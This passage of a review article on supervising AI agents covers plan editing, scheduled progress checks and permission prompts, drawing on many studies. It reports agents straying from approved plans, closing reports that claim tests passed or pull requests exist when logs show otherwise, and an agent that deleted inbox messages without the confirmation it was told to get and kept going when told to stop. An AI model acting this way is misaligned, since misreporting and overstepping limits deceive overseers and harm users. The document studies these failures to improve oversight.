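The experiment has several limits. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was far weaker than today's models, and the flaw in task 1 came from limiting each step to one action, which many agents do not do. The bank accounts and bookings were simulated, so participants risked none of their own money. They also could not return to the plan once execution had begun, and one said they would have preferred to plan, test, observe and then plan again.

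*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that cycle with a newer model, GPT 5.1. Its 35 participants planned kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as setting a table, and could watch each plan in a simulation before the robot moved. Everyone used three versions of the interface: one with no visible plan, one with a read-only high-level plan, and one that let them open and edit every movement. The editable version gave people a stronger sense of control than the version with no plan, and they revised their plans almost twice as often. But task completion did not differ significantly between versions. The editable plan was also more work than the read-only one, but significantly so only for the easiest task, clearing the table.

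Deleting a step is particularly risky. It was also the most common edit that participants in He and colleagues' study made with buttons, with 394 deletions compared with 183 additions and 126 splits. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested how an incomplete plan affects a coding agent. The standard plan for fixing a bug had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study varied this plan across 21,120 runs with four models. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, but leaving out only the reproduction or validation stage generally lowered it further. Part of the damage came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which began to issue malformed commands when the plan changed. Even so, the result suggests that deleting a step that looks dispensable, as the traveller might with "Check dates", can make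 the outcome worse.

### Whether the agent follows the plan

Editing a plan can give the user strong control over where an agent starts. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that were identical except for one priority, such as whether to look at hotel ratings or prices first. Across customer-service and office tasks, swapping the priority changed by 60 to 99 percentage points the probability that the agent would look up a particular item first. But when Li and colleagues let agents finish 1,080 tasks, having a plan did not consistently improve success. The success rate with a plan ranged from 19 points lower to 8 points higher than without one, and for the customer-service tasks no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

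The "default trap" in the title is a mistake in judging whether an agent follows its plan. In one set of retail tasks, the plan strongly affected which record an agent looked up first, but this was clear only when the plan differed from what the agent usually did. The agent looked up one record first 85% of the time with no plan, 91% of the time when the plan gave that record priority, and 0.3% of the time when the plan gave priority to a different record. A user who approves a plan that matches what the agent would have done anyway therefore learns very little about whether the agent follows instructions.

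Following a whole plan is harder than starting in the right place. Oota and colleagues gave agents a plan, then let them choose each action based on what they had just seen, as many agents do. A run passed if it included every step that the researchers could check, in the planned order, even with other actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the task. On the fourth, a web-browsing test, 42% to 68% passed. Runs with longer plans passed less often. For the household tasks, 37% to 50% of runs with four or five planned steps passed, compared with 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

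These percentages are rough because it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic check agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Liu and colleagues found that reminding the agent of the plan every five steps improved success rates across their four models. They suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. That would also explain why a developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* made the agent refer back to the plan at each step.

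A stricter method uses ordinary software to give the agent its steps in order. For one model on the household tasks, following a fixed plan this way raised the success rate from 48% to 56%, and letting the agent revise the remaining steps as it went raised it to 63%. Oota and colleagues also report 92%, but that method carried out several plans and kept the best result, so some of the gain came from the extra attempts. On the web-browsing test, holding the same model to a fixed plan reduced its success rate from 47% to 37%.

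### What agents did in real coding sessions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Such sessions can show how often agents depart from their plans in ordinary work, which laboratory tasks do not. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message to the developer. To make these comparable, they sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

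They measured departure from the plan as

divergence = 1 − (length of the longest matching sequence) ÷ (number of planned steps),

where the matching sequence contains the planned steps that also appear in the log in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It actually reads the file, runs the tests, and then edits the file twice. Two of the three planned steps match in order, giving a divergence of one third. The average across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan was slightly higher, at 0.357. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps.

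The measure could overstate or understate how closely agents follow their plans. It compares only types of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still count as following its plan. The error could go the other way because a language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' messages, and a manual check found that 33 of 171 steps did not appear in those messages. Many of the plans were intentions that the agent announced partway through the work, which the developer may never have reviewed. The study is therefore better evidence of how closely agents keep to their own stated intentions than of how closely they follow plans that a user has formally approved.

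Agents that strayed far from their plans did not appear to write worse code, since developers were no more likely to change or remove it later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this finding to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that plans are resources people draw on while they act and do not control the action. Later edits are a crude test of quality, though, because developers cannot correct mistakes they have not noticed.

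Developers who want to know what changed often read the agent's closing report. On average, these reports referred to about one action in eleven, mostly because they were short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims, each of which could count towards only one action. Such a report could cover at most 7% of the session, even if every claim was accurate.

False or unsupported claims are a greater concern. When the researchers checked 99 claims against the logs by hand, they found a supporting action for only 36. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched through the test files without running any of them. Another mentioned a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), but the log showed no sign that the agent had created one. The claims were not a representative sample, so the proportion does not apply to reports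 in general. The researchers had hoped to use a language model to estimate the general rate, but it accepted 66 of the same 99 claims and agreed with the human judgement only 56% of the time, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log of its work. The correlation was 0.55, but some of it follows from how they defined the measures. If the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so only an agent that strayed can produce a report that is closer to the plan. The evidence that agents change their account of the work to fit the plan is therefore weaker than the correlation suggests.

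### When a departure matters

Departing from a plan is sometimes good judgement. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing a bug when the problem was easy, but followed the plan more closely when it was hard. Agents also fixed a few bugs only when they had no plan. In those cases, the standard plan had required a test to reproduce the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty one, then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Abandoning the plan at that point would have served the user better.

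Other departures from the plan make the user's approval meaningless. The Lisbon traveller approved the plan on the understanding that the total would stay under €900, that payment would come after the choice of hotel, and that the itinerary would go only to the manager. If the agent breaks one of those conditions, it is doing something the traveller never agreed to, even if the other seven steps go exactly as planned. By contrast, the traveller probably does not care whether the agent searches for hotels before flights, and would be glad if it skipped the hotel search because the conference had reserved cheap rooms.

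An agent could therefore choose its own method but have to consult the user before it crosses a limit, takes an irreversible action out of turn or drops a check the user was counting on. It would also have to disclose smaller changes, because they may matter to the user in ways the agent doesn't recognize. Closing reports don't reliably disclose such changes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface instead compare the plan with the log and show which planned steps have no matching action.

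### Other benefits of reviewing a plan

Accuracy may be too narrow a test, because planning together may also give the user and the agent a shared understanding of the task that helps with later work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with developers, describes co-planning as a way to establish common ground, identify the key requirements and make later oversight easier. Schroder and colleagues found some support for this among users. Of their 35 participants, 19 said that seeing the robot's steps helped them understand the plan, and some used the steps to work out how to reword their request. Both findings rest largely on what people said, and neither study shows that better understanding led to better work.

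Another reply is that planning draws out preferences the user would not have thought to mention. He and colleagues could not test this, because they compared every plan with a fixed correct answer and participants had no preferences of their own to add. Kumar and colleagues could, because some of their participants were making things such as a personal budget or schedule. With the plan mode, people stated their preferences earlier and added detail to their requirements about three times as often. But they stated almost the same number of new requirements, an average of 6.5 with the plan mode and 6.4 without it, which fits with how little the finished spreadsheets differed.

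Correcting the agent earlier may be enough to make reviewing a plan worthwhile, if it prevents laborious corrections later. In the same study, participants spent an average of 1.4 turns refining the finished spreadsheet after using the plan mode, compared with 2.2 without it. The agent also generated about a third less text. Planning did not save participants time, as tasks took 10.4 minutes with it and 8.8 without. Early correction helps least on tasks like these, which were short and had results that were easy to redo. For longer coding work, Abubakar and colleagues propose comparing how quickly a project accepts changes made with and without a saved plan, and how often developers later reverse them.

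## When the agent should stop for a progress check

At a scheduled check, the user has results to confirm, whereas reviewing a plan beforehand means predicting what will go wrong. The agent starts the check, so the user doesn't have to keep watching for problems. On the Lisbon trip, the agent might stop after the "Choose flight" step and show the conference dates beside the flight it picked.

Every check takes the user's attention, and a traveller who has to inspect all eight steps might as well book the trip without the agent. Checking only at the end is risky because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one step's success doesn't affect the next, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). In the other 65% of runs, someone has to find the first mistake, and the agent has to repeat that step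 and everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically to choose the checks that minimize the user's expected time to reach a correct result.

### How people look for an agent's mistakes

The model describes what users do when an agent gets something wrong. To find out, the researchers watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including travel planning, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. Most people went through the same four stages:

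1. Confirm: they compared the final screen with what they had asked for.
2. Diagnose: if it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and examined the steps in order until they found the first bad one.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the step and all the later ones.

Errors were harder to diagnose when the agent's description of a step did not match what it had done. In one travel task, the list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so anyone reading only the list would have missed the error.

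Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let people take over its screen at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

### The timing model

Suppose a run has *N* steps and the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*. The agent continues to step *j* and then asks the user to check its work. If the user finds no errors, the agent continues from *j*. Otherwise, the user finds and corrects the first wrong step, *m*, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The work then counts as confirmed only up to step *m* − 1.

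The expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*·*V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*)·[(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum Σ runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean the following:

- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm the work at a check.
- *d* is the time needed to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- *f* is the time needed to explain the correction.
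- *r* is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- *P* is the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right. It is the product of their individual reliabilities, each written *p*.
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one, so the steps before it are right and step *m* is not.
- *V*(*k*) is the lowest expected time from step *k* to the end, using the best choice of next check. *V*(*N*) is zero because the task is finished.

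The full model lets the times vary from step to step, but this version uses the same times for every step and leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes equally long under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop *f* when they calculate the schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by solving the smallest part of the problem first and reusing the answer in larger parts. The program starts with the case where only the last step remains, so the only possible check is at the end. It then moves back one step at a time, compares every possible next check, and stores the best one. If the user finds an error, the agent looks up the stored answer for the point it has returned to. If the correction changes the remaining plan, the program runs again on the new steps.

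### A two-step example

Take a task with two steps of equal reliability *p*. Set *c*, *d* and *r* to 1 and leave out *f*. When only the second step remains, the user confirms it, and if it is wrong, inspects it, waits for the agent to redo it and confirms again:

*V*(1) = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 + 1 + *V*(1)), which gives *V*(1) = (3 − 2*p*) / *p*.

From the start, the first check can come at the end or after step 1:

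*T*(0, 2) = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 + 2 + *V*(0)) + *p*(1 − *p*)(2 + 1 + *V*(1))

*T*(0, 1) = 1 + *p*·*V*(1) + (1 − *p*)(1 + 1 + *V*(0))

*V*(0) is whichever of these two is smaller.

| Reliability of each step | First check at the end | First check after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 8.00 |

When each step has a reliability of 0.9, both are right 81% of the time, and a user who waits until the end then needs only one check instead of two. At 0.5, the agent gets both steps right on the first attempt only a quarter of the time, so waiting usually means searching through more steps and redoing more work. Checking early and waiting until the end break even at a reliability of about 0.62. The 8.25 figure assumes that the agent switches to the early check if it has to start again. A user who always waited until the end would need 8.5.

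An early error spoils more work in a longer run, so early checks are worthwhile even when steps are much more reliable. Zhou and colleagues calculated schedules for a 16-step image-editing task, using times of 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. The schedules had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 0.70 or lower. The number of checks fell quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check remained. When the researchers made a few steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

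### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played Overcooked. Simulation let the researchers set each agent's speed and decide where it would go wrong, using errors they had seen real agents make. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. When participants found an error, they marked the first wrong step and the agent redid the work from there.

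The model's checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. The saving was about 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the user had already spent time confirming good work and little remained to redo.

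Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time on average, because they had to think only about the most recent steps. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less waiting for the agent to redo work.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end. Most disagreed that the pauses had disrupted their work. Neither their preference nor the time saved measures whether the finished work was better.

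The average saving applies only to runs that go wrong, because the comparison paired trials that each contained an error. At the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and the additional checks could only lengthen those runs. The design may also have put the model at a disadvantage. When all steps are equally reliable, the first error is more likely to come early than late. With the image-editing settings, nearly half of first errors would fall in the first third of the run, where checks save the most.

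A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so it can't show that the schedule is better than pausing every three or four steps. Zhou and colleagues addressed this only in simulation, where they gave every step the same chance of becoming a check and averaged 5,000 runs for each setting. Too few checks led to time-consuming repairs, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. When steps are about equally reliable, the number of checks seems to matter more than their positions, and a simple rule might provide most of the benefit. Choosing the right number would still require an estimate of how often the agent fails.

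### When right and wrong are unclear

The model works only if the user can tell at each check whether the agent has made a mistake, and in many tasks this is unclear. In the first study, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether that was a mistake. A traveller who asks for something cheaper at that point may be forming a preference rather than correcting an error, and the model doesn't account for the value of doing so.

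Agents also tend to be weaker at such tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The model's yes-or-no check is therefore poorly suited to some of the work where an agent most needs human judgement.

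### When users miss the error

In the model, a user who looks at faulty work always notices that it is faulty, but real users missed an error in five of the 40 trials in the first study. Three of those trials were in Overcooked, where people noticed that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake. The agent had kept acting after that mistake, and they expected it to fix the problem. People miss flaws in written plans far more often, as He and colleagues' experiment showed.

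Under this schedule, an error missed at a check becomes harder to find later. Once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything up to that point as correct and starts any later diagnosis after it. If the traveller overlooks the wrong dates at the first check, the model will later direct them to search only the steps after that check, which don't contain the error. More frequent checks do not solve this problem if users only glance at each one. Users may be especially likely to approve polished work without examining it closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

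### When agents repair or compound their errors

The Overcooked players had some reason for their expectation. In the model, an agent never recovers from a mistake without the user, but real agents sometimes notice a failed action and try something else. An agent that reliably repaired its own errors would need fewer checks. But self-correction can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to reconsider can make it abandon a correct answer.

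It also describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps in models that answered without first reasoning at length. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stayed relatively stable when it used its thinking mode. An early check is more useful for models that don't reason at length, because it can remove a mistake before it leads to others. But if the error stays in the model's context during the redo, the second attempt might be less reliable than the first.

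### When the user is doing something else

About 78% of what Zhou and colleagues call user time was time the agent spent working. Participants waited while it worked, so they saved time whenever the agent avoided repeating work. Someone who answers email during the run loses much less time when the agent repeats a step, but may lose more at each check, because they have to interrupt their own work and remember what the agent was doing.

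The model can reflect this with a lower *r* and a higher *c*, both of which move the checks further apart. But the model has no term for the time an agent spends waiting for a user who has left. An agent that pauses ten minutes into a three-hour job might still be waiting when the user comes back from lunch. A designer could let the agent continue with work that does not depend on the answer. On the Lisbon trip, for example, it could search for hotels while it waits for the traveller to confirm the flight.

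### More reliable agents and longer runs

Agents are improving quickly but still fail often on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them, so a schedule based on one average would check too often on some kinds of work and too rarely on others.

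A rule of thumb shows what such improvements mean for checking. Zhou and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from their costs when a run is long, errors are rare and all steps are alike. With a check every *n* steps, confirmation costs *c* / *n* per step. If *q* is the probability that a step goes wrong, each error means inspecting about half the interval and redoing about half of it, which costs roughly *qn*(*d* + *r*) / 2 per step. The total is lowest when

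*n* = √(2*c* / (*q*(*d* + *r*))).

With the image-editing times, if the error rate is 1% per step, the best gap between checks is about 12 steps. Because of the square root, cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the gap, to about 25 steps. On a 100-step task, raising overall success from 23% to 46% would mean cutting the error rate per step from about 1.5% to 0.8%. The best gap would then grow from about 10 steps to 14.

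Longer runs can cancel out this reduction. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and so does one with a 0.25% error rate over 400 steps. The rule gives about eight checks for the first run and 16 for the second. People who use better agents for longer tasks may therefore face more checks per run, even though each check covers more work.

Those checks would also find fewer errors, with about one in nine revealing a mistake in the first case and one in 16 in the second. People may look less carefully after a long series of correct results, as AMBIPOM's users did as a session went on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checks on very reliable agents will serve mainly to keep users' trust at the right level, but they did not test whether occasional checks do that.

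These calculations assume that failures happen independently at a steady rate, but there is good reason to doubt this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that attempted software tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. Under these assumptions, a redone step has the same chance of success as before, so enough attempts will eventually finish any task. When the agent can't do a step, a check is instead useful because it lets the user take over or give up early.

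OpenAI's figures suggest the same problem. If failures came at a steady rate per hour, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete about 21% of six-hour ones, well below the 35% that OpenAI estimated for the longer group. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, although this might explain the gap and analysts have concluded it from METR's data. If each task has a steady failure rate but some tasks are easier than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, so the average failure rate will appear to fall over time.

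Using repeated runs of the same tasks in an older set of METR's data, Zhao found evidence against a steady or falling failure rate for five leading models. The result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data and, on the newer set, also on how METR obtained the human completion times. Checks should come closer together where errors are more likely, so if agents fail more as they go on, evenly spaced checks leave too much unchecked work near the end.

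Zhou and colleagues propose getting round this uncertainty by estimating each step's reliability from use, as α / (α + β), where α is a running count of successes and β of failures. If a benchmark suggests starting with nine successes and one failure, the initial estimate is 0.90. Ten confirmed steps raise it to 0.95, while a single failure at the start lowers it to about 0.82. Checks would be frequent with an unfamiliar agent and become rarer as its successes accumulated, much as one participant described supervising a new employee. The weakness is that an error the user misses counts as a success, so careless checking would lead the agent to ask for fewer checks.

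Users may also disagree with a schedule that reflects the real error rate. Participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but the model scheduled more because agents often got shopping tasks wrong. Some participants wanted closer checking of tasks they considered important, such as planning a trip, but the model counts only time and doesn't factor in importance.

### Actions that the agent cannot redo

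A schedule that saves time can be dangerous when a run includes a payment or an email. Suppose each step of the Lisbon trip is 99% reliable. With the image-editing times, the model would schedule one check, after Email itinerary, when the agent has already charged the card and written to the manager. The chance that at least one of the six steps before Pay has gone wrong is about 6%. If the booking is non-refundable and a mistake makes it worthless, skipping a ten-second check before payment costs the traveller an average of about €53.

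Zhou and colleagues suggest including money and risk in the cost of redoing a step, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is estimated to be. If the cost of redoing Pay were high enough, the check would come earlier, just before that step. But someone would have to decide how many seconds of checking €900 is worth, and the harm from an email to the wrong person is hard to express in such terms. A mandatory check avoids that calculation. Even with one, a traveller who has confirmed the first six steps has not seen the amount the agent will enter in the seventh, so catching a mistake there requires an approval gate on the payment itself.

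## Asking permission before an action

An approval gate requires the agent to get the user's permission before an action such as Pay or Email itinerary. Approval gates guard against the consequences of that single action, whereas scheduled checks are for catching errors that have built up in the work so far.

### Which actions need a gate

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents operating a computer through its screen ask permission when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope of the task. It says designers should explicitly choose a level of oversight for money transfers, deletion, password handling, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. Magentic-UI has permission checks of this kind, called action guards.

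Horvitz's rule for deciding whether to act or ask combines several of these triggers. The agent must be surer of what the user wants when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, so it needs to ask permission before such an action even when it is fairly confident.

Effects on other people are a separate reason to ask. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar does not authorize an agent to cancel someone else's meeting, and access to a customer's account does not give it authority over every traveller on a booking. The paper also argues against a single autonomy setting for a whole agent, because the same agent takes both trivial and serious actions. It suggests grouping low-risk actions and pausing before the first action with real consequences.

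### What the prompt can show

A permission prompt can show the agent's proposed command, its effect, or how it fits into the rest of the run.

| The prompt shows | Before Pay | Before Email itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| The command | Submit the payment form | Send itinerary.pdf |
| Its effect | Charge €870 to your card, with no refund | Send itinerary.pdf to your manager |
| Its place in the run | The hotel dates come from last year's conference page | The file contains your passport number, copied from the booking form |

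Coding agents often show only the command when they ask permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports of file damage to prompts that didn't show how a command would affect the user's files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says a prompt should state the exact effect and the remaining alternatives, because a vague request for confirmation leaves the user to investigate.

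### Whether the prompt appears in time

A permission gate should protect users because it blocks any action they refuse. This works only if the prompt appears before the harmful action, the user understands what the action will do, and they think about it before answering.

Some products do not always ask. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, although the ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission. A draft is much less serious than a sent email, and both products may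 have changed since. But users who expect to be asked may not notice when an agent acts without asking.

An agent may ignore an instruction to ask before acting, so the instruction can't reliably replace a permission check enforced by software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

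People may not correct a risky action even when they can see it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening did not improve as much. Participants did not rate any strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences were in trust.

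This result is more favourable to planning than that of He and colleagues' 248-person experiment, in which editing plans did not improve average accuracy. The studies measured different things, and an agent can avoid a harmful action and still fail its task. For gates, the important finding from Chen and colleagues is that intervention depended both on having the right controls and on users recognising when their judgement was needed.

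### Whether the prompt makes the consequences clear

A permission prompt can describe an action accurately but omit what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

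Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action and recipient. It also states in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the supporting events. The ledger takes this history from software that records the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

The software tracks the set of sources, *L*(*z*), behind each file *z*. If the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then *L*(*z*′) includes everything in *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ). The passport number would therefore be among the sources of an itinerary based on the booking form, even if the agent had left the number out. This approach is cautious and can produce false alarms.

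Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's restrictions. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, but the log only listed events in order.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
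| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

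Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only ten in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, users would stop about three more unsafe actions with the ledger than with the short description, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend roughly twice as long on a typical decision. That may be worthwhile for payments and for emails containing personal data, but hardly for every click. Users who saw so few unsafe requests would probably also become less careful than the volunteers were.

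### Whether the user pays attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

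These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the results from direct observation are much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

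The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention under repeated requests is called approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the approvals, since more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests from earlier work, or cared less because the code was not their own. If they cared less for that reason, developers would refuse the command more often on their own projects, though the experiment does not show how much more often.

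High approval rates in ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a careful user would have approved them too. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. The difference suggests that people will object when a prompt gives them something substantial to judge, although they may reject a plan only to ask for a better one.

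*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people review code written by agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of it and left 28% fewer comments on particular lines. The paper attributes this mainly to habit, arguing that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would still inspect the code as thoroughly as before. That argument is open to doubt, because it is sensible to check a reliable colleague's work less. The paper accepts that some of the reduction may be rational, and reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had improved.

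*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking for permission too often can make an agent less safe. In the trip example, a traveller who has already clicked through 40 prompts for opening web pages may click through the payment prompt too.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of permission prompts. Each of the 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

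The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model judged each action beforehand, allowing eight and leaving ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide. The third group wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Every permission prompt described the action in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved.

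| | Approve every action | Automatic judgement | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Automatic judgement removed eight prompts without hiding any overreach, but this did not lead people to refuse more of it. A session with 18 prompts is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the result does not show whether fewer prompts would help someone who faces hundreds.

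The policies protected people least. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than having people approve each action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The 14.5-point gap between the policies and automatic judgement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants in the policy group later than everyone else, but the results were similar without them.

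The policies were weak mainly because they left most decisions to prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have been the safest rule, since none of the day's tasks required that information, but participants could not know that in advance.

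It is unclear why the policy group approved so much. People inclined to refuse may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive participants to answer the prompts. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the group blocked less overreach even when the automatic blocks count as refusals.

Approving overreach is not always a mistake. In all three groups, more than 80% of people who received the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome even though they had not asked for it. The experiment therefore overstates how often the gates failed. But participants in the policy group also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that they had said, before the session, the assistant should never do. They may have been less cautious because no real money or data was at stake.

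Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the policy group, who wrote rules, and either of the others. Writing rules also left people with less protection than the other designs did.

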